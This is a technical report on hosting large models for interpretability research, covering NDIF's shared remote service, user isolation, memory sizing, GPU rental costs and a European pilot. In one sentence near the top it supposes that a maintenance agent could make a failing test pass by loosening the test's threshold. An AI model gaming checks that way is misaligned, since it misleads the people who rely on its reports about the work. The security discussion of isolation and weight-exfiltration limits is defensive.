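*vLLM-lens* reports that agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. That was earlier in 2026, and newer models may do better. The weakness matters because a mistake about how the engine tracks requests could mix up activations from different prompts, while a fault in a new hook usually affects one activation.

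Agents therefore considerably reduce the work of upkeep, but they don't eliminate it. A team with an end date could leave behind a good test suite, a schedule for running it and an agent that proposes repairs. It would still need to name someone who can judge whether a repair is right, approve the release and pay for the GPUs to test the largest models at full size. An agent that can change both the library and its tests also needs an outside check, because it can make a failing test pass by loosening the test's threshold.

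## Sharing one hosted model among many remote users

Llama-3.1-405B's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a laptop or a single GPU can hold. NDIF keeps large models like this on its own GPUs and runs many people's experiments on the same copy, a practice called co-tenancy. A researcher with a laptop can therefore run the landmark experiment on a very large model. The code barely changes, but it passes through several more layers of software and shares the model with other users' code.

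### One request, from laptop to result

This example measures how far the model leans towards "Paris" over "Rome":

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B")

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in", remote=True):
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    lean = (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).save()
```

`paris` and `rome` are the two words' positions in the model's vocabulary. The first line loads an outline of the model without its weights. nnsight also needs an API key, a free code that identifies the user, which it can read from the `NDIF_API_KEY` setting on the researcher's computer.

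Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described the server in January 2025, and Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) later rewrote how nnsight sends requests and receives results. Put together, the steps are as follows, though NDIF may have changed parts of the server since:

1. nnsight packs the source code of the tracing block, along with any outside values it uses, into a compressed request.
2. It opens a connection for status updates and sends the request to NDIF's web front end, which returns a job number.
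3. The request joins a queue. Ray, an open-source system for distributing work over many machines, then passes it to the right model, which is already in GPU memory.
4. A model this large runs on several GPUs by tensor parallelism. The first GPU process sends the whole experiment to the others. If the experiment uses an activation whose pieces are on different GPUs, the server joins the pieces, lets the experiment read or edit the full tensor, and splits it up again.
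5. The first process collects the saved values and puts them in a store.
6. nnsight receives a message that the job is complete and downloads the result. `lean` is now an ordinary value in the researcher's notebook.

While this happens, the researcher sees the job's status change from queued to running to completed, according to nnsight's release notes. Each layer can fail in its own way:

| Layer | Example of a fault | What the researcher notices |
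|---|---|---|
| nnsight on the laptop | The experiment uses a helper file that the server doesn't have | An error about a missing module |
| Front end | The API key is wrong | A rejected request |
| Queue | Someone else's long job is ahead, or the model isn't loaded | A wait |
| Model code on the server | The server has a different version of Transformers | Possibly nothing |
| Joining pieces across GPUs | The pieces are in the wrong order | Possibly nothing |
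| Result store | The researcher saved far more than necessary | A slow download |

A version mismatch is the easiest silent error to run into. The experiment uses the server's copy of Transformers, regardless of which version the researcher has installed. For example, a notebook that works on a laptop with Transformers 4.53 could hit the tuple problem on a server with a later version.

In January 2026 Fiotto-Kaufman added a `compare()` function that lists the differences between the user's environment and the server's, highlighting important packages such as Transformers and PyTorch. The same update let a laptop with Python 3.10 use a server with Python 3.11, because nnsight now sends source code instead of Python's compiled bytecode, which differs between Python versions. nnsight now also has a `register` function for sending helper files with the request.

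A researcher with one GPU can check the whole path by running the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B both locally and remotely. The results should agree apart from rounding. But this doesn't test step 4 properly, because a model that small probably runs on a single GPU at NDIF too.

### What to compute before downloading

The example saves one number. If the researcher had saved all the logits for a 1,000-token prompt, the server would have sent 128,256 scores for each token, one per vocabulary entry, or about 257 megabytes in total.

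Activations can be much larger. Each token in Llama-3.1-405B has a residual stream of 16,384 numbers, so one layer's activations for a million tokens come to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 32.8 \text{ GB}$$

At 60 megabytes per second, downloading one layer takes about nine minutes, and downloading all 126 would take 19 hours. But if the researcher only wants the average activation at one layer, the server can average the million lists and return one list of about 33 kilobytes.

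Training can also run on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that trains a probe there and downloads only the finished probe. nnsight also has sessions, which send several forward passes as one request. In activation patching, the clean activation can then stay on the server until the patched run uses it, and the user downloads only the final score.

Computing on the server works best when researchers already know what they want to measure. Someone who is still exploring may prefer to download the activations once and try several analyses on them. lmprobe, a separate library for training probes, supports this approach. According to its *Remote Execution* guide, it stores remote activations on the user's machine, so repeating an analysis doesn't require another request. This is often simpler for a few thousand tokens from one layer, because the download is small.

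Keeping downloads small could also help protect a model's weights. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed that companies could offer access to the internals of closed models through a service like NDIF, with a limit on how much data leaves it. A trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights out would take 200 days, which would give the provider time to notice. The same limit would stretch the 32.8-gigabyte download to more than three days, so the limit would be acceptable only if researchers could do most of their analysis on the server. NDIF currently hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download anyway.

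### Waiting in line

In the January 2025 design, the server ran different users' experiments one at a time on the same loaded model, without reloading the weights in between.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested this with between 1 and 100 simulated users. Each sent Llama-3.1-8B a short prompt and saved the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in a straight line with the number of users, and response times also became more variable. This is what a queue should produce. If $N$ requests arrive together and each takes $t$ seconds, the median time to a result is

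$$\frac{N+1}{2}\,t$$

With 100 users and 0.3 seconds per request, that is about 15 seconds, and the last person waits 30.

The test used tiny requests of similar size, so it is weak evidence of how a real mix of jobs would perform. A ten-minute training run at the front of the queue would delay everyone behind it by ten minutes. Users who follow the advice to do more work on the server therefore make others wait longer.

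The team planned to combine several users' prompts in one forward pass and give each experiment access only to its own rows of the batch. vLLM-Lens separates requests in a similar way. Combining prompts would make better use of the GPUs, but an error in the row numbers could give one user another user's activations. NDIF now says its users share models simultaneously, which could mean either that their prompts run in the same forward pass or that they take quick turns.

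### Keeping users apart

Suppose an experiment contains this line:

```python
model.model.layers[5].mlp.down_proj.weight[:] = 0
```

If a researcher's code damages a model on their own computer, it affects only that copy, and only until the next reload. On a shared copy, the same code could silently corrupt the results of everyone who uses the model later. This could easily happen by accident. Someone with bad intentions might also try to read other people's prompts or attack the computing cluster.

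The 2025 design had two protections. First, experiments could not access the model's parameters directly. This cost users less than it might seem, because they could imitate a change to the weights by changing activations. If $x$ is the input to a linear step with weights $W$, then

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W\,x$$

The researcher can read $x$, compute $\Delta W x$ and add it to the step's output. For that experiment, the model behaves as if its weights had changed, but the actual weights, which all users share, stay the same.

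The second protection was a whitelist of the operations the server permitted. An experiment at that time was an intervention graph made up of named operations, so the server could check each operation against the list.

That check became much harder with version 0.5 of nnsight, which NDIF (2025) announced in June, because experiments are now ordinary Python. Python objects are connected to one another, so even code that starts from an empty list can reach almost any class in the running program. The packing format is also a risk. nnsight uses the cloudpickle library to turn Python objects into data. Data in this format can run code as soon as the receiving program unpacks it, so a check after unpacking may be too late.

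NDIF's user guides don't explain how the current server isolates each user's code. The server may still restrict what that code can import or do, but the 2025 whitelist may no longer work as it did. NDIF publishes the server code, so a team that plans to run its own copy can and should inspect the isolation before giving outsiders access.

A common way to protect a shared server is to run each user's code in a separate process, without access to files or the network and with limits on time and memory. But interpretability code has to exchange activations with the model during a forward pass, and moving them between processes adds delay, especially if an experiment edits every layer. The server could also run a fixed prompt after each job and compare the logits with stored values, which would catch most accidental damage to the weights but not data theft.

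Garçon, the internal Anthropic tool that inspired much of TransformerLens's interface, gives each user a separate copy of the model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's 2021 description, Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code, which makes sharing a copy unsafe. Ten people each using their own copy of a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B would need 8.1 terabytes of GPU memory for the weights alone, compared with 810 gigabytes for one shared copy. Separate copies may be acceptable for a company whose researchers use its GPUs all day, but they would be wasteful for a public service with many occasional users.

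nnsight has since moved closer to Garçon, because users can now send ordinary Python. NDIF still depends on sharing, so it needs stronger isolation than it did in 2025. A smaller service could compromise by giving each research group its own copy of a medium-sized model and sharing only the largest ones.

Users have to trust the server as well. In the January 2026 version of nnsight, the server can have the client run part of an experiment on the researcher's machine and upload the result. This is useful for combining local and remote work, but it means a compromised server might be able to do harm beyond NDIF.

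### Petals and the speed tests

In Petals, a third approach, volunteers each host some of a model's layers on their own computers, much as BitTorrent users each supply part of a file. A prompt passes from machine to machine until it has gone through the whole model. Researchers' code stays on their own computers, so it can't interfere with anyone else's. But the volunteers' machines handle the activations, so a faulty machine or a dishonest volunteer could return wrong values.

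To change the residual stream midway through the model, a Petals user has to download it, edit it and send it back. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, one layer of a model as wide as Llama-3.1-405B produces 21 megabytes of activations. At 60 megabytes per second, transferring them takes about 0.35 seconds in each direction, and an experiment that edits ten layers needs ten round trips. Researchers with the necessary hardware can avoid some of these transfers by hosting the layers they want to change.

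Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two systems by running private copies of both on a server with one A6000 GPU, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. Ordinary inference ran at similar speeds on both, but NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching because it changed the activations and computed the score on the server. The test didn't include a real swarm of volunteers' computers, whose connections would probably be slower and less reliable.

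They also compared NDIF with running nnsight directly on a machine with H100 GPUs. The task was to patch a batch of 32 "John and Mary" examples using Meta's OPT models. Times are in seconds.

| OPT model | Load on own machine | Patch on own machine | Set up with NDIF | Patch with NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
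| 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

The paper reports a roughly constant communication overhead, though it ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for most models and was 0.85 seconds for the largest. It also reports that remote execution improves the runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more. But patching alone was slower with NDIF at every size, so the improvement comes entirely from not having to load the model. With loading time included, NDIF ties with local execution at 350 million parameters and is already faster at 1.3 billion.

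How much this matters depends on how many runs a researcher does after loading the model. For the 66-billion-parameter model, the advantage disappears after about

$$\frac{23.70 - 0.42}{2.74 - 1.89} \approx 27 \text{ runs}$$

The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, which the team also tested, gives about 114 runs, so patching each of its 5,120 attention heads once would be faster on the researcher's own GPUs, unless they grouped the runs into sessions to save communication time.

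These results date from January 2025 at the latest. They used the old intervention graph and models from 2022, so they are a poor guide to NDIF's speed today. They also don't measure the service's main benefit, which is access to large models for the many researchers who don't have an idle machine with four H100s. For them, a three-second wait for a result from a 66-billion-parameter model is excellent.

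### What NDIF offers now

NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists four models. It labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", which presumably means they are already on GPUs, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 "warm", which presumably means they need some time to load. The two warm models can't both fit in the memory of NDIF's one machine with eight H200 GPUs, so some swapping is unavoidable.

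All four are old by the standards of late 2026, so on-demand loading matters more. In September 2025 NDIF said that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face, and invited researchers to apply for a pilot. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now advertises on-demand loading, with examples including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. It also advertises loading checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints are hard to study through ordinary commercial services because there is little demand for half-trained models.

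The first person to request a model doesn't get the main speed advantage shown in the benchmark, though, because the server has to load the model first. Llama-3.1-70B took 44 seconds to load in the 2025 tests, so at the same rate a model with 405 billion parameters would take about four minutes. Requests for many different models could also force the server to remove some models from memory to make room for others.

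Access is free, but sources differ on who is eligible. NDIF's *Get Started* says all the models are open for public use, while the lmprobe guide says NDIF restricts access to users based in the US. According to NDIF's more detailed infrastructure page, users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and they create an account through CILogin, a login service for research institutions. A researcher in Europe with a co-author at an American university should therefore qualify. People who don't write code can run experiments on NDIF's models from a browser using Workbench, a web app that entered public beta in October 2025.

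Less information is available about limits and reliability. NDIF tracks each user's activity to share resources fairly, but its introductory guides don't state a quota, a maximum job length or a guaranteed uptime. They direct users to a status page that lists the current models, and users can also check from a notebook, through nnsight, whether a particular model is running. The number of papers that use NDIF shows that researchers can get work done with it, but not how often they have to wait or retry.

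Most research can tolerate the uncertainty. Researchers can develop an experiment on a small local model, run it on the large model well before a deadline, and save the results to their own disk. A public website, or a university class of thirty students who all need answers within the hour, has less room for delay. A team supporting uses like these can run NDIF's published server code on its own GPUs, but it must then match library versions, manage the queue, and keep each user's code separate.

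## Sizing the hardware and estimating the yearly compute cost

A team that wants to host a model itself first has to work out how many GPUs it needs. That depends mainly on memory:

$$M = P \times b + M_{\text{cache}} + M_{\text{saved}} + M_{\text{gradients}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter. The other terms are the memory needed for the KV cache, captured activations and gradients.

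Each Nvidia H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, according to *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)*, a page from ACCESS, the programme that allocates supercomputer time to US researchers. A node (one server) with eight H200s therefore has 1,128 GB of GPU memory. Llama-3.1-405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, which leaves 318 GB for everything else.

The KV cache grows with the length of the text. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, and each stores keys and values for eight heads of 128 numbers, so one token takes

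$$2 \times 126 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.52 \text{ MB}$$

A 100,000-token document needs 52 GB, so the node can hold about six at once if it stores nothing else. DeepSeek R1 compresses its keys and values, so it needs only about 0.07 MB per token.

Captured activations can take more memory. Saving the residual stream after every layer takes 4.1 MB per token, or 41 GB for 10,000 tokens. During capture, software can move these activations to the server's ordinary memory, which is usually larger than the GPUs' memory.

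Gradients need the most memory, because PyTorch has to keep many intermediate values from the forward pass to calculate them. For Llama-3.1-405B, this is roughly 230,000 values per token in each layer, most of them in the MLP, or 58 MB per token over all the layers. The spare 318 GB would hold the values for only about 5,500 tokens. PyTorch can discard some of them and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes longer. Gradients for the parameters themselves would need another 810 GB at 16 bits, so nobody can train the whole model on this node in the ordinary way.

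A team should also leave a memory margin. By default, vLLM uses about 90% of each GPU's memory, which would reduce the usable total from 1,128 GB to about 1,015 GB.

### Models that don't fit at 16 bits

The largest models the vLLM-Lens developers tested have between 671 billion and a trillion parameters. All are mixture-of-experts models, so the GPUs have to hold every expert even though each token uses only a few.

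| Model | Parameters (billions) | Size at 16 bits (GB) | Size at 8 bits (GB) | Room left on eight H200s (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 140 | 70 | 988 at 16 bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 810 | 405 | 318 at 16 bits |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 1,342 | 671 | 457 at 8 bits |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 1,490 | 745 | 383 at 8 bits |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 128 at 8 bits |

A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on one node in theory, but vLLM's default memory margin would leave only about 15 GB for the cache and activations. At 16 bits, the model needs two nodes.

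These are still good examples of large open-weight models in late 2026, but a team shouldn't plan for them alone, since later models may be larger. Those models may also take longer to arrive. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) carried a notice that US limits on advanced computing could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027 and lengthen the gap between releases from Moonshot, Kimi's developer, to a year or more.

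### What lower precision may do to a result

Storing parameters in fewer bits means rounding them, which engineers call quantisation. In a simple version, the software takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value and divides the range into equal steps. With $k$ bits, each weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{k-1}-1}$$

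Suppose the largest weight in the group is 1 and another is 0.2. At 8 bits the step is 1/127, and 0.2 becomes 25/127, or 0.197. At 4 bits the step is 1/7, and 0.2 becomes 0.143.

The rounded model can mislead a researcher even when it gives nearly the same answers as the original. Suppose that in the landmark experiment, rounding raises the "Paris" minus "Rome" difference by 0.2 in the patched run only. If the clean and corrupted runs are 8 apart on this measure, a true patching score of 0.75 becomes 0.775, but if they are only 0.5 apart, it becomes 1.15. Patching scores are therefore less reliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small.

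In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding error can also send a token to a different expert when two experts have almost equal scores, which abruptly changes the activations in that layer. Gradient methods may not work at all, because many of the fast GPU programs for low precision support only the forward pass.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how much lower precision affects interpretability results. The vLLM-Lens developers ran their lie-detection probes on an 8-bit version of GLM 5 to measure speed, and didn't report whether the probes gave the same answers at 16 bits. Good benchmark scores wouldn't settle the question either, because a benchmark averages over thousands of answers, while a patching experiment may rely on a few dozen prompts.

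Some models are released at low precision, so running them at that precision loses nothing. DeepSeek released R1 with most of its weights at 8 bits, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its weights at 4 bits. A 16-bit copy of either contains no extra information. The concern applies to models such as Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta trained and released at 16 bits and which other people then convert to fewer bits.

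A researcher who has to use a model at reduced precision can run the same experiment at both the reduced and original precision on a smaller model from the same family. For an important result, it may be worth renting enough GPUs for a day to repeat the final runs at the original precision. Either way, the paper should name the exact version of the weights.

### What NDIF has to work with

According to a copy of NDIF's home page, the service uses one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, an older and smaller GPU. NDIF's official infrastructure page confirms both kinds of node but not the counts, which are probably right. The machines belong to Delta, a supercomputer at NCSA. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight H200 nodes, each with 2 TB of system memory, so NDIF would be using one-eighth of Delta's H200 nodes.

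The A40s have 48 GB each, or 192 GB per node. Llama 3.1 70B fits on one such node at 16 bits with 52 GB to spare, so NDIF could serve it there and save the H200s for larger models. All six A40 nodes together have 1,152 GB, slightly more than the H200 node, but they aren't a good substitute for it because 24 GPUs running one model across six machines would spend much of their time waiting for data to cross the network.

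DeepSeek R1 fits on the H200 node only at 8 bits. Kimi-K2.5 would barely fit at 8 bits and would not fit at 16. NDIF's reported hardware is therefore enough for most of the models in the table but has little room for anything larger.

Such nodes are fairly new in public computing. NCSA's director, Bill Gropp, told AIwire (2024) that extra money from the National Science Foundation would pay for nodes with more than a terabyte of GPU memory, and that he hoped they would help research on explainable AI. Each node of NCSA's newer machine, DeltaAI, has only 384 GB, from four 96 GB GPUs (NCSA, *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*), so even an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-405B needs two nodes.

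### The price of a year

For $N$ GPUs that stay on all year at a price of $p$ per GPU-hour, the cost is

$$C = N \times 8{,}760 \times p$$

Eight GPUs running all year use 70,080 GPU-hours. An H200 rented for $6.88 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes, so the year would cost about $482,000. The price had risen 14.7% in a week, and at the previous week's $6.00, the year would cost about $62,000 less.

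Other sellers' prices give quite different totals. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out eight-H200 nodes in blocks reserved in advance, and its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed them from $5.97 per GPU-hour in August. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* worked out at $6.31 in December 2025. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) listed single H200s from a smaller provider at $4.59 in October and put the large clouds at $10.00 to $10.60 without a reservation.

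| Price | Date | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvislabs | October 2026 | $4.59 | $322,000 |
| AWS, reserved block | August 2026 | $5.97 | $418,000 |
| CoreWeave | December 2025 | $6.31 | $442,000 |
| EconoTimes, market price | November 2026 | $6.88 | $482,000 |
| Large clouds, as reported by Jarvislabs | October 2026 | $10.00–$10.60 | $701,000–$743,000 |

Jarvislabs was comparing competitors with its own offer, so its figure for the large clouds may be high. Vantage's price-tracking page *p5en.48xlarge* listed an Amazon H200 node at $63.30 an hour without a reservation in May, or $7.91 per GPU.

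Prices are also hard to predict. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that Amazon raised the hourly price of its cheaper H200 node from $34.61 to $39.80 in January 2026. By August it was $47.76, 38% more than at the start of the year. In late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia's chips. A budget for 2027 could reasonably use $480,000 as its central figure, but it should still work if the price is a third higher.

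List prices may overstate what customers pay. For the H100, the H200's predecessor, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A service that will run all year should ask for a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of these contracts for the H100 also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

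AI companies have been cutting their prices for generated text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The cuts don't help an interpretability project much, because those companies sell a model's output but not its activations.

### The price of a useful hour

A node costs the same whether or not anyone sends it an experiment. If the GPUs are busy for a share $u$ of the year, each useful GPU-hour costs

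$$\frac{C}{N \times 8{,}760 \times u} = \frac{p}{u}$$

At the November price of $6.88, this gives:

| Share of hours in use | Useful GPU-hours per year | Cost per useful GPU-hour | Cost per useful hour of the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,008 | $68.80 | $550 |
| 60% | 42,048 | $11.47 | $92 |

NDIF doesn't appear to publish its own share, so 10% and 60% are only illustrations. A low figure is quite plausible for a research service, because people work in the daytime, conference deadlines bunch their requests together, and a typical experiment is short. A service also can't aim for 100%, because the queue grows as the share approaches it, and users who want quick answers stop using the service.

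Anyone who reports this share should say whether it counts all the hours a GPU is occupied or only the hours it is computing. A GPU can sit idle with a model in memory while its user plans the next experiment, so counting occupied hours would make almost any service look efficient.

### Ways to lower the bill

| Arrangement | GPU cost |
|---|---|
| Eight H200s all year | $482,000 a year |
| Eight H200s for one day a week, at Amazon's August price | $60,000 a year |
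| Llama 3.1 70B on two H200s all year | $121,000 a year |
| A model with 30 billion parameters on one H100 all year | $26,000 a year |
| Sixteen H100s for a single day | $1,100 |

Using a smaller model saves the most without making anybody wait. It is also the easiest saving to overlook, because a service gets more attention for hosting a very large model than a medium-sized one that people use every day. A sensible service might keep a 70-billion-parameter model running and offer very large models only part of the time.

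A weekly schedule suits the largest models. The team can announce that Llama-3.1-405B will be available every Wednesday, and researchers can prepare their jobs on a smaller model beforehand. Amazon's blocks run from one day to several weeks, and customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead, ITPro reports. A weekly schedule works better for finished code than for exploration, because someone who finds a bug on Thursday has to wait six days to rerun the experiment.

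Loading models on demand, as NDIF does, lets one node serve more people. It raises the share of hours the node is in use but doesn't reduce the bill, because the team still pays for the node while it is idle. The bill falls only if the team can return idle GPUs to the provider or give them to other users.

The cost also depends on the choice of GPU. In late November an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, less than half the price of an H200, but had more than half as much memory, at 80 GB. Sixteen H100s cost less than eight H200s ($47.20 an hour against $55.04) and hold more (1,280 GB against 1,128), but the team has to split the model over two machines. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, with 288 GB each, could replace two H200 nodes. The B300s are cheaper at EconoTimes' prices ($87 an hour against $110) but more expensive at Amazon's August prices ($112 against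 $96), so a team should get quotes for both.

Donated supercomputer time can remove the rental bill, and NDIF gets its computing capacity this way, from Delta, according to the NDIF project page. But somebody still pays for the time, and it is scarce. ACCESS deducts three times as many units for an H200 hour as for an A100 hour, so running one eight-H200 node for a year uses 210,240 of Delta's units. Supercomputer centres also mostly run jobs that finish and make way for others, so a service that runs continuously needs a special arrangement, which the centre may not renew. A team should know the market price of the time it receives. At November's rate, five years of one H200 node would be worth $2.4 million, about a quarter of NDIF's $9 million award.

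Renting by the job is cheap if the job is well defined. Running the vLLM-Lens probes on Kimi-K2.5 took under four and a half minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $3.50 at November prices, not counting the time to load the model. Goodfire's collection of three billion tokens took ten machines about six hours. If those were H200 nodes at $55 an hour, GPU rental would have cost about $3,300. Spot machines, which the provider may take back at short notice, can cost less than half the normal price. They are fine for a collection run that saves its progress, but not for a live service.

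### When to rent and when to keep a node running

Most individual research groups should rent. A group that needs Llama-3.1-405B for 100 hours a year would pay about $5,500 at the November price. Keeping a node running all year would cost nearly 90 times as much.

A shared node saves money when many people each need a little computing at unpredictable times. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests of three seconds each over a four-hour afternoon. The GPUs run for only five minutes, but renting the node for the afternoon costs $220. If 20 researchers do the same on separate nodes, the total cost is $4,400. One shared node could handle all their requests, which take 100 minutes to run, in the same four hours for $220.

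To find the break-even point, divide the yearly cost of the shared node by the hourly price that researchers would otherwise pay:

$$H = \frac{C}{r}$$

If researchers would otherwise pay a large cloud provider $80 an hour for a node, a $482,000 shared node breaks even at about 6,000 rented hours a year, or 29 four-hour sessions a week. At Jarvislabs' price of $36.72 an hour, breaking even would take 63 sessions a week. Those sessions add up to more hours than a week contains, so the shared node could save money only by serving several people at once. Neither figure includes the staff who run the service, which would raise the break-even point.

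Availability can matter more than price. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out by early 2026, and Jarvislabs warned in October that GPUs listed as available often had a waiting list. A researcher with a deadline in two weeks may prefer a queue on a shared service to a cheaper machine that no provider has available. The oversupply in November may have eased these shortages, but they could return.

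Before committing to a permanent node, a funder could give researchers cloud credits for a year and record how they use them. The same $482,000 would pay for 96 grants of $5,000, each enough for about 90 hours on an eight-H200 node. If most recipients run a few large jobs, credits are the better long-term arrangement, and the funder can stop them without shutting anything down. A shared service would probably be cheaper if recipients mostly leave rented GPUs idle between short experiments. Credits would also do little for researchers who can't set up a model across eight GPUs themselves.

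## Onboarding and supporting users

Free GPUs are useful only to researchers who can run experiments on them, so someone has to show new users how to run their first experiment and answer their questions when a later one fails. The fullest public account of this work comes from the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), an NDIF-compatible service. A master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, a small German university, tested eDIF with outside researchers from 12 May to 25 June 2025.

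### The eDIF pilot

In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe installing NDIF's published server code on one machine with eight 48 GB Nvidia A6000 GPUs. They followed NDIF's deployment guide and had advice from its staff. The server accepted ordinary nnsight experiments and ran them in order of arrival.

The team advertised by email and on Discord, and 29 researchers applied. It chose 16 people from seven European countries who had experience in interpretability, needed a lot of computing, and had proposed experiments that the machine could run. The team gave them three starter notebooks. One showed how to connect to the server and set up an access token. The other two worked through whole studies, one on gender bias in a model's output and one on neurons related to a protective instinct. Halfway through, the team collected feedback and made improvements.

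Three models were available for most of the pilot. The two larger ones are Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model.

| Model | GPUs reserved | Memory reserved (GB) | Size of weights at 16 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 | 141 |

The models together took up all eight GPUs, but their weights filled only about 41% of the memory. The server couldn't put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 small had a 48 GB card to itself, and its weights used about half a percent of that memory. The larger models needed some of their spare memory for activations, but the team still considered the arrangement wasteful. The team also had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error.

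### What worked

Participants rated eDIF's onboarding and ease of use 4.2 out of 5 on average, and its intuitiveness 4.0. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, another third estimated 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. All who answered wanted to keep their access. Traffic grew from a few requests a day in mid-May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June, and the server completed most of them.

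These survey results are weak evidence. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, but don't say how many. Nearly all their percentages are close to multiples of one-sixth (33%, 50%, 83.3%), which suggests that about six people responded. In that case ten of the 16 didn't answer, and people who had given up on the service were probably less likely to fill in the survey. If those ten had given an average score of 3, the average for onboarding across all 16 would have been 3.4.

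The time savings are also uncertain because the pilot had no comparison group. Participants estimated their own savings, and nobody did the same work without eDIF. Savings depend on the hardware each person already had. Someone with a good GPU at work might save no time, while someone who lacked one couldn't have done the experiment at all without eDIF.

The 700 requests show that the server could handle a moderately busy day, but they don't show that it had many users. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on five pairs of prompts takes 720 patched runs, so one researcher running a loop could produce that much traffic in an afternoon. The team attributes the late rise to growing familiarity with the system, but the rise came in the last week of the project, so a rush to finish is at least as likely.

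Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU. When the team asked what to add, people requested both larger models and compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. Many participants probably benefited mainly from not having to set up a machine, and a much cheaper server could provide that benefit.

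### What failed

Some activation downloads took up to 30 minutes. Participants suggested compressing the results and asked for a way to run several steps as one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. nnsight's sessions already allowed some of this, so a fourth notebook about working on the server might have solved part of the problem.

Models sometimes froze, and jobs stopped partway through. Models split over several GPUs occasionally crashed when an experiment tried to use shared parameters. Participants wanted the software to reconnect and retry automatically. The team had good dashboards for load and errors but no automatic alerts, so an administrator had to check a dashboard to discover a problem. This is tolerable with 16 users, but a larger service would need alerts and a person whose job is to respond to them.

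The team also tried to move the service to a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University, which gave it access to eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, or four times the memory of its own server. Changing from Nvidia to AMD was fairly easy because PyTorch hides most of the differences. The supercomputer's rules caused more trouble, because NDIF's server runs in Docker, a system for packaging software that requires administrator rights, and users of a shared supercomputer don't have them. The team had to rebuild the core services in Apptainer, an alternative that lacks some of Docker's features, and write scripts to replace the missing features.

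Even then, the supercomputer gave each job a fixed time limit, so the service couldn't run continuously. The team got a reduced version working as a separate test system and stopped there for lack of time. A university that offers supercomputer time to a project like this should therefore agree on permanent nodes first.

### Does eDIF still run?

At the end of the pilot, the participating institutions confirmed that the Ansbach server would stay available to selected users. They were also negotiating for access to H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University.

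The project was still active a year later. *Research project* (2026), a notice dated 23 June from the University of Würzburg's AI and Robot Law Research Centre, invites people to test a prototype that Ansbach students were building with eDIF for users who don't write code. According to Ansbach University of Applied Sciences' *No-Code/Low-Code Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Models*, a larger project on the same theme will run from 2027 to 2030, with federal funding and with Heilbronn and Northeastern as partners. It is meant to produce methods and a web-based prototype, and the description doesn't mention eDIF or a permanent service.

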